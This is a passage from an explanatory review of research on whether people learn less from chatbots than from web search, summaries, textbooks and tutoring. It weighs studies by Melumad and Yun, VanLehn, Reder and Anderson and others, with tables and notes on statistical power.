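| Critical reasoning (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Perceived learning (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

Neither of the two main outcomes, new arguments and critical reasoning, differed significantly between the groups. The groups also gave similar ratings for trust in the information and the efficiency of the tool. In both groups, about two-thirds of people kept their original opinion. People who started with strong opinions tended to find fewer new arguments and reason less well, whichever tool they used. Yu and colleagues suggest that what people bring to such a topic may matter more than the tool, though they treat this as an idea for further research.

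This result is a useful challenge to Melumad and Yun, because combining sources should matter most for debated topics. There are several ways both results could be right.

Most adults have already heard the main arguments about school uniforms, so participants had little to learn from either tool. The count of new arguments also has a weakness that Yu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They had planned to compare the number of arguments before and after, but most participants didn't repeat their earlier ones, so the researchers counted new ones instead. Participants may have already known some of these and left them out of the first list. Someone who looked nothing up and thought for another minute might also have produced one or two, but the study had no such comparison group.

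Listing arguments is also different from integrating them, since a person can collect three points from a chatbot or three websites without asking whether they conflict. The reasoning score comes closer to measuring integration because it is higher when people consider more than one perspective, but it is based on an explanation of two to five sentences. Melumad and Yun's participants had more room to show detail, but what they wrote could also depend more on how much effort they wanted to make.

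In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning than the web users. In Yu and colleagues' smaller study, chatbot users spent almost 50% longer than search users and did about equally well. Yu and colleagues consider that the chatbot may have been more engaging or that its long replies may have been slow to read. Both sets of results make sense if learning depends largely on time spent with the material, though the chatbot users in the smaller study would then have learned less per minute. Neither team randomly assigned people to spend more or less time, so this explanation remains a guess.

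The search group may also have done little integrating. Its members averaged 4.23 queries and clicks combined in about five and a half minutes, so many of them could have opened only a few pages. If they barely compared documents, the chatbot users were at little disadvantage for not comparing any.

The last possibility is that a difference exists but the experiment was too small to find it. Yu and colleagues planned for 202 participants, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5. With the 194 they analysed, the chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 was about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for new arguments runs from roughly 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more, so the experiment is good evidence against a large disadvantage for the chatbot but weak evidence against a small one. Melumad and Yun's first experiment, with 1,104 people, had about a 90% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.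 A sample that large can detect differences too small for an individual learner to notice.

The difference in outcome measures seems the most important of these explanations, because it would matter even with unlimited participants. Melumad and Yun measured something close to what people chose to do with their knowledge, while Yu and colleagues measured how many points people could add to a list. Neither study tested whether people had built a connected account of the subject that they could still use later.

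### Using a chatbot and sources together

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) tested the combination of AI and web search, which the other studies left out. They randomly assigned 96 vocational college students to use AI only, web search only, or both, and told all three groups to verify what they found. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

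The AI-only group finished fastest, reported the lowest mental load and trusted the results most. But its members paid less attention to evidence from sources, tried less often to check one source against another and revised their answers less. The web search group compared sources more and took the longest. Students with both tools checked the most. They spent 27.9% of their viewing time on source evidence, and 78.1% of them tried to check a claim against another source. They also scored highest on a new task similar to the one they had practised.

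That last result measures assisted performance, because students kept their assigned tools during the new task. Students with two tools may have done better because they had more help, and nobody tested what they could do later without it. Students who looked longer at sources and cross-checked more scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for which tools they had and their experience with such tools. This fits the idea that comparing documents helps, but careful students may check more and also score higher for other reasons. Looking at a source also does not show that a student understood it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, notes in discussing another study that gaze patterns alone do not establish that a person has integrated information.

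The experiment shows that an AI answer on the screen doesn't always stop people from consulting sources. The students with both tools checked more than those with only web search. But they had instructions to verify, and Ma and colleagues caution that students might not bother in ordinary life. The ChatGPT users who had links mostly ignored them, which suggests that this caution is justified.

Outside the laboratory, people often have access to both chatbots and search engines. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, analysed browsing records that end in 2024 and found that most chatbot use took place alongside ordinary search, while sessions with a chatbot alone were rare. A strict choice between a summary and its sources is therefore somewhat artificial. But a person may search for shoes and ask a chatbot about aspirin in the same session, so these records don't show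 how often people compare an answer with its sources. Habits may have changed since 2024.

A ready-made synthesis makes integration mostly optional. Search engine users who want an overall view have to assemble it from separate pages, though they may do this badly or stop after one page. A chatbot gives its users an overall view at once, so they do further work only if they decide it is worthwhile. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News Explores that following a chatbot's links or checking its facts would provide some of the benefits of web search. He thinks the new research shows that people don't naturally use chatbots as well as they could.

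A disagreement that the chatbot leaves out is harder to make up for. Suppose Daniel reads that healthy older people shouldn't start taking aspirin, but the answer doesn't mention that experts once recommended it. He can still connect the answer to what he knows about blood, or ask why bleeding is a risk. But he can't reconcile two claims when he has seen only one, and the answer gives him no reason to look for the other.

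## What a long text adds to a summary

A chatbot's answer is usually much shorter than a long text, so it has to leave a lot out. In the gardening experiment where Melumad and Yun gave everyone the same facts, the web pages and the summary differed in how they presented them, so we can learn little from it about what readers lose when material is cut. Psychologists tested this around 1980, using textbook chapters and summaries of them.

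### Textbook chapters against their summaries

In *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, Reder and Anderson (1980) compared chapters from college textbooks in several fields with summaries about a fifth as long that gave only the main points. They tested students 20 minutes, one week, and 6 to 12 months after the students had studied one version or the other. At every delay, students answered more questions correctly, and answered faster, when they had studied the summary.

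Students who read the summaries also did better on questions that required them to combine facts, which test comprehension. They were better prepared to learn new, related material too. Reder and Anderson call this transfer, though it is not the same as solving a new kind of problem. Underlining the main points in the chapters did not remove the summaries' advantage.

*The Role of Elaborations in Learning a Skill from an Instructional Text* (Reder, Charney and Morgan, 1985) reports that Reder and Anderson had run ten such studies by 1982. In the early ones, students had the same amount of time for either version. Someone who needs 25 minutes to read a chapter could read its summary five times instead, so students might have done better with summaries only because they spent longer on each main point. To check this, Reder and Anderson showed each main point on a computer screen for the same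 length of time in both conditions, and gave students reading the longer version extra time for the details that followed. These students still did worse. Reder also found an advantage for summaries when students studied at home at their own pace.

Reder and colleagues suggest that details can interfere with recall. Ruth's chapter may explain that valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and then describe what valves are made of and how surgeons replace them. When she is later asked about valves, these extra details can make the main point harder to recall.

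Chapters had no advantage over summaries after several months. This counts against the idea that a longer text helps simply because it has more details. Many psychologists had expected extra details to help because each one gives the reader another way to recall the main point. If so, the advantage should have been greatest after several months, when readers had forgotten some of the details.

The size of the summaries' advantage is less certain. Reder and Anderson did not word the main points identically in the two versions, so clearer sentences in the summaries may explain part of it. Later experiments with psychology textbooks kept the wording the same and let students set their own pace. Two days later, students remembered the main ideas about equally well from either version, but the full version took roughly twice as long to read. A summary therefore seems at least as good as a chapter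 for learning main points.

But a summary contains the main points, so a test of main points suits it. A student who learned from the chapter how surgeons replace valves got no credit for knowing that. Students also did not have to carry out a procedure, reconstruct an author's argument or say when a claim stops being true. And the summaries covered the main points of a whole chapter, whereas Daniel's chatbot covers only what he thinks to ask about.

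### Examples and practical skills

Examples help people learn how to do something. Reder and colleagues wrote two versions of a manual for the IBM Personal Computer with the same basic information, but one added explanations and examples. In the first experiment, people who had never used a microcomputer read one version and then had to carry out tasks on the computer without the manual. Half of them knew the tasks before they started reading, which the researchers expected would lead them to think of their own examples. Participants performed better if they had read the fuller manual, and also if they had known the tasks in advance.

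A second experiment tested two kinds of added material separately. Examples of how to write a command helped both novices and experienced computer users. Explanations of the basic concepts and when to apply them made no reliable difference. The experiments therefore give only limited support to the case for long books, because many consist largely of explanations of concepts.

Reder and colleagues think examples help here because using a computer requires more than remembering a fact. The user has to choose the right command and enter it in the exact form, and a complete command shows that form better than a general rule does. Someone learning to solve equations or write a legal contract may need examples for the same reason. A chatbot can supply as many as Daniel wants, but he has to realise he needs them.

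It also matters whether the reader or the text supplies the example. Reder and colleagues cite experiments in which readers who could draw on relevant knowledge, and so mentally add to the text, remembered its gist better. A summary leaves room for Daniel to do this, but he may not.

### Gaps that some readers can fill

Some of the words in a long text explain how its ideas are connected. In 1996 the psychologists Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch tested which readers benefit from such words. They gave each school student one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The versions differed in how clearly they connected neighbouring sentences and how clearly they showed each paragraph's place in the text.

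Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the text that made the connections explicit. Students who knew more did better with the text that left gaps, mainly on tasks that depended on a good situation model, such as drawing inferences and solving problems. McNamara and her colleagues argue that the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out the connections themselves, which made the gaps a desirable difficulty for them.

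An earlier experiment, from 1984, seems to show the opposite. According to Reder and colleagues, Heinz Mandl and two co-authors found that adding elaborations to a text helped only readers who knew a great deal about the topic. Other readers did worse with the elaborated text than with the plain version.

Both results could be right if the effect of a longer text depends on whether the added words explain links between ideas or add details. Beginners need the links because they can't supply them, but further details may overwhelm them because they can't yet tell which ones matter. For experts, the links are a problem because they spell out what the experts could have worked out themselves, but further details are easy to absorb. If so, a beginner like Daniel might learn most from a fairly short answer that explains every connection, and a cardiologist from a terse one.

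### Repetition and sustained attention

A book also keeps its reader on one subject for days or weeks, and its author may return to important ideas several times. Spreading study over time is one of the Bjorks' desirable difficulties, and the evidence for it is strong in general. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) note that reviews have often found a benefit, including for recalling paragraphs, although longer gaps between sessions sometimes did not help.

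The evidence for rereading whole texts is less encouraging. Callender and McDaniel's *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts* reports four experiments with textbook chapters or a magazine article. With a few exceptions, rereading did not significantly improve scores on multiple-choice questions, short answers or summaries. Greving had seventh graders reread a text either immediately or a week later, and found no advantage to waiting.

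Neither experiment tests the effect of returning to a topic later in a book, as when an author uses valves to explain heart failure three chapters after introducing them. The reader then has to recall the earlier explanation and use it for something new, which should help more than rereading the same page. This is a reasonable inference from research on spacing and recall, but the experiments on rereading do not confirm it. Daniel could also get spaced repetition by asking about valves again next week, but with a book, the author arranges it for him.

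The small amount of evidence here on long texts and attention concerns attention during reading, and it favours short texts. Learning and the Brain (2021), which runs conferences for teachers, describes an experiment by a team led by Forrin in which students' minds wandered unintentionally 19% of the time with one-sentence passages and 24% with long ones. The difference is small, and it can't show whether people who read books for years become better at concentrating, which is what people usually claim when they defend long texts as exercise for the attention.

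### Reasons, conditions and the limit of compression

A long text can also show why its author believes something. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection fits into a paragraph, but *On the Origin of Species* begins with pigeon breeding, then builds the case and answers objections over several hundred pages. Someone who has read only the paragraph could get full marks on a test of main points without being able to say how strong the case is, or how much of it would remain if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. This is an argument for length rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that readers follow the reasoning to the end.

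The conditions under which a claim holds are easier to lose. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a summary becomes more useful as it gets shorter only up to a point. Their title comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer spends millions of years finding that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, and nobody remembers the question. They express the value *V* of a summary of length *L* as:

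*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) / *C*(*L*)

As a summary gets shorter, it takes less attention to read, but the reader can reconstruct less of the source from it. At first, the saving in attention outweighs this loss. The summary remains almost entirely safe to act on until it omits the conditions under which its claims are valid, and then it becomes sharply less safe.

The table applies the formula to an article about aspirin, with invented numbers and minutes of reading as the cost.

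| Version | *R* | *U* | *C* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Summary that includes who should take aspirin | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| "Aspirin prevents heart attacks" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The single sentence leaves out who benefits, so following it could harm a healthy reader. If *U* had remained at 1, the sentence would still have scored 1.0 and looked like the best version by far.

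Spitale and Germani offer the formula as an illustration and do not measure its terms. The formula divides by reading time, so it ranks texts by value per minute and puts the full article last, even for a reader who needs everything in it.

The point at which *U* collapses depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone deciding whether to read a research article may need only the direction of its findings, while someone writing medical guidelines needs to know which patients took part. Spitale and Germani worry most about good summaries that people later reuse for another purpose. For example, Daniel might ask a chatbot for one sentence on aspirin while revising for a quiz, and a year later repeat it to his healthy 70-year-old father. Better AI models would not prevent this kind of error, because the sentence was adequate for the quiz. Spitale and Germani call this a prediction, since nobody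 has yet tracked AI summaries from one use to the next.

The evidence that AI summaries lose conditions is firmer. Spitale and Germani cite research by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals. Most of the models broadened the papers' conclusions, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of their summaries. For example, "the drug helped these patients" might become "the drug helps patients". The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with expert summaries of the same clinical articles. If 10% of the expert summaries contained one, about 35% of the AI summaries would. Peters and Chin-Yee published this in 2025, so current models may do better.

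People distorted research findings long before chatbots. Spitale and Germani describe a 2009 analysis of all the citations surrounding a single scientific claim. Authors had restated findings without their conditions and turned hypotheses into facts merely by citing them. These distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

Links to sources could let readers recover what a summary leaves out, but only if the sources support the claims and readers follow the links. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 language models working as research agents, in which more than 94% of the links worked but the sources supported the sentences citing them only 39% to 77% of the time. Most of the ChatGPT users in Melumad and Yun's research did not follow the links.

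Spitale and Germani think the strongest objection to their argument is that people often choose between a summary and nothing, and even a summary that overstates a finding may be better than nothing. Some AI summaries are also very good. In a study with ten physicians, the best models' summaries of clinical texts were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. But those physicians knew enough to fill in missing context, and Daniel usually doesn't.

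All this is about the quality of summaries, not what readers learn from them. To measure what readers lose, an experiment would have to give one group a full text and another an AI summary, then test both groups some weeks later on the text's conclusions and the conditions under which they hold.

### How much do readers get from books?

The case for long texts also assumes that readers absorb much of what they read. The researcher and software designer Andy Matuschak doubts this in his 2019 essay *Why books donʼt work*. He writes that when he discussed serious non-fiction books he had read, such as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he discovered that he had absorbed only a few sentences' worth. He could sketch the main claims, but one basic question showed that he had never understood them. Such books take six to nine hours to read, and he suspects that only a small minority of readers absorb most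 of what they hoped to.

Matuschak blames the form of books, which implies that people learn by reading sentences one after another. He thinks they learn by doing something with the ideas. Some readers do this unprompted, asking themselves what an idea reminds them of or whether it conflicts with an earlier one, and noticing when they have stopped following. But many adults lack this skill, and using it takes effort that readers also need for understanding the subject. Textbooks provide exercises, but they still leave readers to decide which ones to do and what to do when they get stuck.

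He admits that he found no formal studies of how much people absorb from such books, so he bases his estimate on his own experience and that of people he has talked to. Conversation is also a demanding test, because someone who can recall only a few sentences unprompted might recognise many more ideas on seeing them again, and might learn the subject faster the second time. His explanation of why reading fails is better supported than his estimate of how often it does, because it agrees with the experiments on recall and on generating answers.

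If he is right, Ruth may spend hours on a book and retain little more than the main points, which she could have got much faster from a summary. That would weaken the case for long texts as people actually read them, but it would not mean that people learn more from summaries, since Daniel can read a summary just as passively.

Matuschak's remedy is to build the missing activity into the text. With the physicist Michael Nielsen, he wrote *Quantum Country*, an online introduction to quantum computing that tests readers every few minutes on what they remember and repeats the questions at growing intervals over the following weeks and months. Matuschak also complains that a printed page can't respond to what a reader is thinking, which is something a chatbot can do if the reader tells it.

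## Conversation and text compared on the same content

When psychologists compared conversations with texts that covered the same content, they often found no difference in how much people learned, even though a tutor or chatbot, unlike a text, can respond when a learner is confused. They did much of this work before today's chatbots existed, using human tutors and simpler computer programs. Their experiments, and a few recent ones with chatbots, are the most direct tests of the fourth step in the argument against chatbots, that people who use them learn less.

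### Tutors and texts

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the case for conversation with the example of a student who asks why the heart goes "lub-dub". A tutor could reply with a short lecture on the heart's four chambers, or could first ask the student how many chambers the heart has. The answer may show that the student doesn't know what a chamber is, and the tutor can explain the word before going on.

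The researchers ran seven experiments on physics. In most of them, students first typed an answer to a question, such as whether a car or a truck experiences the greater force when they collide head-on. (The forces are equal, but many people think the truck pushes harder.) Some students then discussed their answer with a human tutor or one of two tutoring programs, which asked questions to draw out whatever was missing. Others read short lessons that the researchers had made by turning one program's dialogues into prose. For example, a question about which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin became a statement that it pulls downwards.

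The table gives average multiple-choice scores, adjusted for what students knew beforehand. "Intermediates" had studied these topics in a college physics course, and "novices" had never taken one. Students took the tests soon after the training, except where the table gives a delay.

| Experiment | Students | Material written for | Dialogue | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intermediates | Intermediates | 76–78% | 79% |
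| 3 (one week later) | Intermediates | Intermediates | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | Novices | Intermediates | 74% spoken, 66% typed | 57% |
| 5 | Novices | Intermediates, shortened | 63–67% | 60% |
| 6 and 7 | Novices | Novices | 47–50% | 49–53% |

Only Experiment 4 showed a statistically significant advantage for dialogue across all students, and it was large (*d* = 1.64 for spoken tutoring and 0.80 for typed tutoring). VanLehn and colleagues conclude that dialogue helps when the material is too hard for students to follow alone but manageable with help. If students can follow the text by themselves, a tutor adds little. In Experiment 1, the readers worked for about an hour, while students in the dialogue groups worked for two to three hours and learned no more.

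Ruth might therefore gain a lot from a tutor if her chapter came from a textbook for cardiologists, but very little if it came from a good school textbook. This is consistent with McNamara's finding that beginners need a text to spell out its connections, since a tutor can supply the ones that a difficult text leaves out.

The results of Experiment 4 warrant caution. The tutor was a person and may have taught things that the lessons took for granted, such as how to treat horizontal and vertical motion separately. VanLehn and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that a tutor's questions kept students from skipping steps, or that students learned from trying to answer and being corrected. Time could also have played a part. Students in the spoken group worked for an average of 167 minutes and readers for 85, although this difference was not statistically significant.

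The evidence that a computer program can provide the same benefit is weaker. In Experiment 5, students who had scored low on the pretest reached 62% with a human tutor and 46% with the text. Such students reached 59% with one program and 46% with the other. Each of these groups had only 7 to 11 students.

Experiments 6 and 7 are the best evidence that dialogue adds little to a text at the right level, because they had the most students. The 101 students given text scored about one percentage point higher than the 66 who used a tutoring program, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about five points in favour of text to three points in favour of dialogue.

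### What the readers did

Earlier research had suggested that a tutor's advantage over a text depends on how active the reader is. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that tutored students usually learned more than students who only read a text or watched a lecture, but usually no more than students who also solved problems or answered questions. Chi and Wylie's ranking would predict this, since answering questions can make a reader constructive.

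In Experiment 2, intermediate students who used a tutoring program scored 73%, while those who only read passages from a physics textbook scored 61%, the same as students who had no instruction. But the textbook passages were also less coherent than the researchers' lessons, and introduced ideas more than they applied them to problems like those on the test.

To separate these explanations, one group in Experiment 6 read the researchers' lessons, questions and model answers without writing anything. They averaged 53%, at least as well as the other groups. In this case, reading worked well when the text explained exactly what students needed. VanLehn later discusses a reading group that did surprisingly well, and suggests that its members may have been less tired because they finished much sooner than the students who wrote essays and talked to a tutor.

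This is some evidence against the idea that passive learning is always worse, but it doesn't refute that idea, because some silent readers may have been explaining the lessons to themselves, and the test came immediately. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, rereading also led to higher scores than recall practice until a few days had passed.

Another way to isolate the effect of conversation is to show it to a second person who can't take part. VanLehn and colleagues describe experiments in which Craig and his co-authors showed a video of each tutored student's session to another student. In two experiments the tutored students learned more, and in two later ones the viewers learned just as much. According to *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue*, pairs of students who watched a video of a tutor talking with a learner engaged more constructively and interactively than pairs who watched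 a tutor lecturing, and this helped explain what they learned.

### How much interaction is enough

VanLehn's 2011 review compared several kinds of tutoring with instruction that covered the same content without a tutor. Human tutors had an average effect of *d* = 0.79, far below the 2 that many educators believed. Programs that gave feedback and hints on each step of a problem did almost as well, at 0.76, while programs that commented only on the final answer had an effect of 0.31. The average tutored student would do better than about 79% of untutored students with an effect of 0.79, and better than about 62% with an effect of 0.31.

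*Interaction plateau*, a page from the learning science research centre LearnLab, describes the idea that grew from such results. Students learn more from help with each step than from reading alone or being told only whether an answer is right, but making the interaction more detailed beyond that level adds little. A program that helps with each step can therefore help nearly as much as a human tutor without holding a real conversation. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting help at the point where the student goes wrong.

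Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutoring programs in VanLehn and colleagues' experiments led the discussion and tried to get each inference out of the student. One program also invited students to ask their own questions, but students rarely did. Daniel asks his chatbot questions and it explains. The experiments therefore show what a well-planned conversation can do, which is more relevant to a chatbot set up as a tutor, but they don't show what happens when the learner leads.

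### A chatbot and a biology textbook

Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026), in *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, came closer to Daniel's situation. They recruited adults in the US who had majored in biology, and analysed results from 124 of them. Everyone watched a 15-minute video about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. They then studied the subject for 15 to 25 minutes with one of three tools, all of which used the same 447 pages of a biology textbook:

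- a chatbot that answered with text and pictures from the book
- the same chatbot without the pictures
- a search tool that highlighted relevant passages and pictures in the book

Both chatbots linked their claims to the textbook. A test followed immediately, with ten multiple-choice questions.

| Tool | People | Average score (out of 10) | Standard deviation | Questions or searches | Edits to notes |
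|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with pictures | 42 | 7.24 | 1.15 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Text-only chatbot | 41 | 6.55 | 1.11 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Textbook search | 41 | 6.77 | 0.93 | 5.3 | 11.4 |

The only significant difference in scores was between the two chatbots, with a *d* of about 0.6. Seven of the ten questions involved pictures, so the text-only chatbot was at a disadvantage. Its users could open the textbook to see the diagrams, but some complained about switching between tabs. The result mainly shows that pictures help people learn a visual subject, and it provides little evidence about the effect of conversation because both groups used a chatbot.

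The comparison between the text-only chatbot and the search tool is closer to the question here, but it is inconclusive. Chatbot users scored 0.22 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 points lower to 0.2 points higher. They also found their tool more engaging and easier to use than search users found theirs. Taneja and colleagues think people may have mistaken easy reading for learning.

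Taneja and colleagues explain the scores with cognitive load theory. They suggest that conversation spares people the effort of searching, while pictures encourage the useful effort of connecting what they see with what they read. They did not measure mental load, so this remains an interpretation. Note-taking may also explain why the search users kept up. The search users edited their notes about 50% more often than either chatbot group, and in the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, note-taking led to better results than using a chatbot.

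The search group also didn't read the way Ruth does. Its members looked at an average of 19 search results, and one was pleased that the tool had saved 20 or 30 minutes of reading. The experiment compared two ways of looking things up in a book after a video had already explained the subject, so it didn't test learning from a chatbot against learning from a chapter.

### Five facts in an essay, a chat or a game

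*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content more strictly. The 43 participants received five arguments for either recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact, such as that recycling a ton of paper saves about 17 trees. Some read an essay written by GPT-4.1. Others talked to a chatbot, or played a text-based game in which they typed what their character did. Nobody could finish the chat or the game until all five facts had appeared.

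People rated the chatbot highest, and it also made the topic seem more important to them. On a quiz 24 hours later, however, the advantage that Alavi and colleagues report is for the game over the essay, even though game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers did. Signs of engagement such as the number of turns, message length and time spent were more closely related to how people felt about the experience than to what they learned.

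A sample conversation suggests why a lively chat doesn't necessarily help people remember facts. The chatbot mentioned that commuters save over $10,000 a year by using public transport, and asked what the user would do with the money. The user said they would buy a laptop and a phone. They could answer without recalling the figure or thinking about where the savings come from. A game might make people use a fact to decide what to do next, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the game's players did better.

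The quiz measured how well people remembered a handful of facts. An essay built around five facts leaves out most of what a long text might offer. The aim was to persuade people as well as teach them, which favored agreeable replies from the chatbot.

### What remains after two or three weeks

Teachers tend to expect books to work better than chatbots. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) asked 75 educators to rank three sources for a student studying alone. Books came first for 39 of them, Google for 27 and ChatGPT for nine.

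The researchers then tested this with 92 students at a South Korean university. Over three days, each student studied astronomy, statistical sampling and databases, using a textbook for one subject, Google for another and ChatGPT for the third. They had 40 minutes and three learning objectives for each subject. Afterwards they drew a concept map and took a test of nine multiple-choice questions. Two weeks later they answered the same questions in a different order.

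ChatGPT users did better at first. Their maps contained an average of 23.8 concepts and 32.8 links, compared with 18.7 and 25.7 for book users. The ChatGPT maps were not significantly less accurate, as measured by agreement with the whole group's maps. Book users also had the lowest scores on the immediate test.

The 2024 version of the paper nevertheless concluded that books were better for long-term retention. In December 2025 Yang and colleagues posted a revision, retitled *Easy Come, Easy Go?*, whose abstract reports that chatbots and search engines led to better immediate results than books and were not inferior in the long term.

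The results in the 2024 version already seem to support the new conclusion. The gap between ChatGPT and books had narrowed after two weeks, but the description suggests that ChatGPT users were still ahead on average. The original conclusion appears to be based on how much people forgot, and the new one on how much they still knew. If, for example, ChatGPT users fell from seven correct answers to six while book users stayed at five, the book users would have forgotten less, but the ChatGPT users would still know more, which is usually what matters to a learner.

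The design of the experiment may have favoured ChatGPT. The researchers had switched off keyword search in the textbook PDFs, so students probably spent some of their 40 minutes looking for the right page. One student complained that there were too many sections to look through. GPT also wrote the test questions, so they may have resembled ChatGPT's explanations more than the textbooks. The immediate test gave everyone some recall practice, which could have reduced forgetting.

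More importantly, the researchers required every student to write down a question, collect notes and then write an answer before moving on. The ChatGPT users therefore did some of the work that, according to the third step of the argument, chatbot users don't do. The experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot this way need not harm retention, but weaker evidence about people who read a reply and close the window.

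An experiment with a longer delay produced a similar pattern. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, randomly assigned students on an information systems course to use a PDF of the course textbook, Google, ChatGPT or no tool. After a lecture on data privacy, students used their tool to answer questions about European privacy law, then took a quiz without it. In two further sessions, they advised an imaginary company and evaluated a privacy policy. Three weeks after the last session, 123 students took another test without tools.

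| Task | Test | No tool | Textbook | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing and understanding | Immediate | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| | Three weeks later | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Applying | Immediate | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| | Three weeks later | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Evaluating and creating | Immediate | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| | Three weeks later | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |

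On the questions about knowing and understanding, ChatGPT users at first scored almost 17 points higher than textbook users (*d* of about 0.9). Three weeks later they scored two points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. Akgun and Toker stress how much the ChatGPT group lost, but it ended up roughly where the textbook group did. ChatGPT would look much better than the textbook on an immediate test alone, and much worse on a measure of forgetting alone.

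The later test used new wording to make it harder to rely on memorised answers. If ChatGPT users had mainly remembered the wording of neat replies, this change would have lowered their scores more than the others'. Their early lead would then have come partly from the textbase, which fades faster than a situation model. But the experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary forgetting.

On the hardest task, the students with no tool had the highest averages on both tests, though none of the differences was significant. All the groups had attended the same lectures, so even those without a tool could draw on what they had learned there. Students may also have revised for the course during the three weeks, which would have made the groups more alike.

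The uneven group sizes are another concern. Of the 152 students who agreed to take part, Akgun and Toker excluded 29 who didn't complete the tasks or follow the instructions, leaving 38 in the ChatGPT group but only 25 in the textbook group. If the students were divided equally among the four groups, each started with 38, so the textbook group lost a third of its members and the ChatGPT group lost none. Students who drop out are often less motivated, so the textbook group's scores may be higher than if everyone had stayed.

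### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Material | Time | Delay before test | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Physics at the students' level | 1 hour for text, 2–3 for dialogue | None | 18–24 | No significant difference |
| VanLehn and colleagues, Experiment 3 | The same, shortened | 41 minutes for text, 61 for dialogue | Up to 1 week | 30–32 | No significant difference |
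| VanLehn and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Physics above the students' level | 1.4 hours for text, 2.8 for spoken dialogue | None | 14–20 | Human tutor better than text |
| Taneja and colleagues | Meiosis, from a textbook | About 18 minutes | None | 41–42 | Neither chatbot significantly different from textbook search |
| Alavi and colleagues | Five facts and arguments | Varied | 24 hours | About 14 | Game better than essay |
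| Yang and colleagues | Astronomy, sampling, databases | 40 minutes per subject | None and 2 weeks | 92, each using all three sources | Chatbot better than book at first, not worse later |
| Akgun and Toker | Data privacy | Three lab sessions of 100 minutes | None and 3 weeks | 25–38 | Chatbot better than textbook on facts at first, similar later |

Only some of these studies hold the content constant. VanLehn and colleagues did so deliberately, as did Alavi and colleagues, and Taneja and colleagues drew everything from one book. Yang's and Akgun's students could get different information from each source, so those experiments compare whole ways of studying. Melumad and Yun's first experiment did the same for web search.

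Neither of the experiments that tested people weeks later found that chatbot users did significantly worse than textbook users. This counts against the fourth step as a general rule. But "no significant difference" can mean either that two methods work equally well or that a study had too few people to detect a difference.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a study can detect. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is:

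*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / *n*)

| People per group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 14 | about 1.1 |
| 41 | about 0.6 |
| 400 | about 0.2 |

Alavi and colleagues' experiment had 14 people per group, so it could reliably detect a difference only if the average person in one group outscored about 86% of the other. Most real differences between teaching methods are smaller than that. Significant results from groups this small also tend to overstate the true difference, because only observed gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations or more reach significance. Confirming the game's advantage over the essay would therefore take a larger experiment.

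With 41 people per group, Taneja and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about two-thirds of a question out of ten, or slightly more after correcting for three comparisons. If text-only conversation lowers scores by a fifth of a question, as their averages suggest, an experiment this size would fail to detect the difference more than 80% of the time.

Akgun and Toker's groups were even smaller. If textbook users really did remember ten points more than ChatGPT users after three weeks, the experiment probably would not have detected it, though a difference that size would matter to a student. Yang and colleagues' design is more sensitive because 92 people used every source, so each person's results could be compared across sources, although they studied a different subject with each one.

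### The missing test of a whole book

No published experiment appears to have had one group read a whole book and another learn the same subject from a chatbot, then tested both some weeks later. Several of these studies gave people a whole textbook or a large part of one, but not enough time to read it. Taneja and colleagues' participants would have had to read about 25 pages a minute to finish. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a student reading 250 words a minute could have read about 10,000 words in 40 minutes, perhaps one or two chapters.

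The participants were therefore looking things up, which a chatbot is good at. A book may have advantages, such as an argument built over several chapters, but a 40-minute experiment is too short for them to appear.

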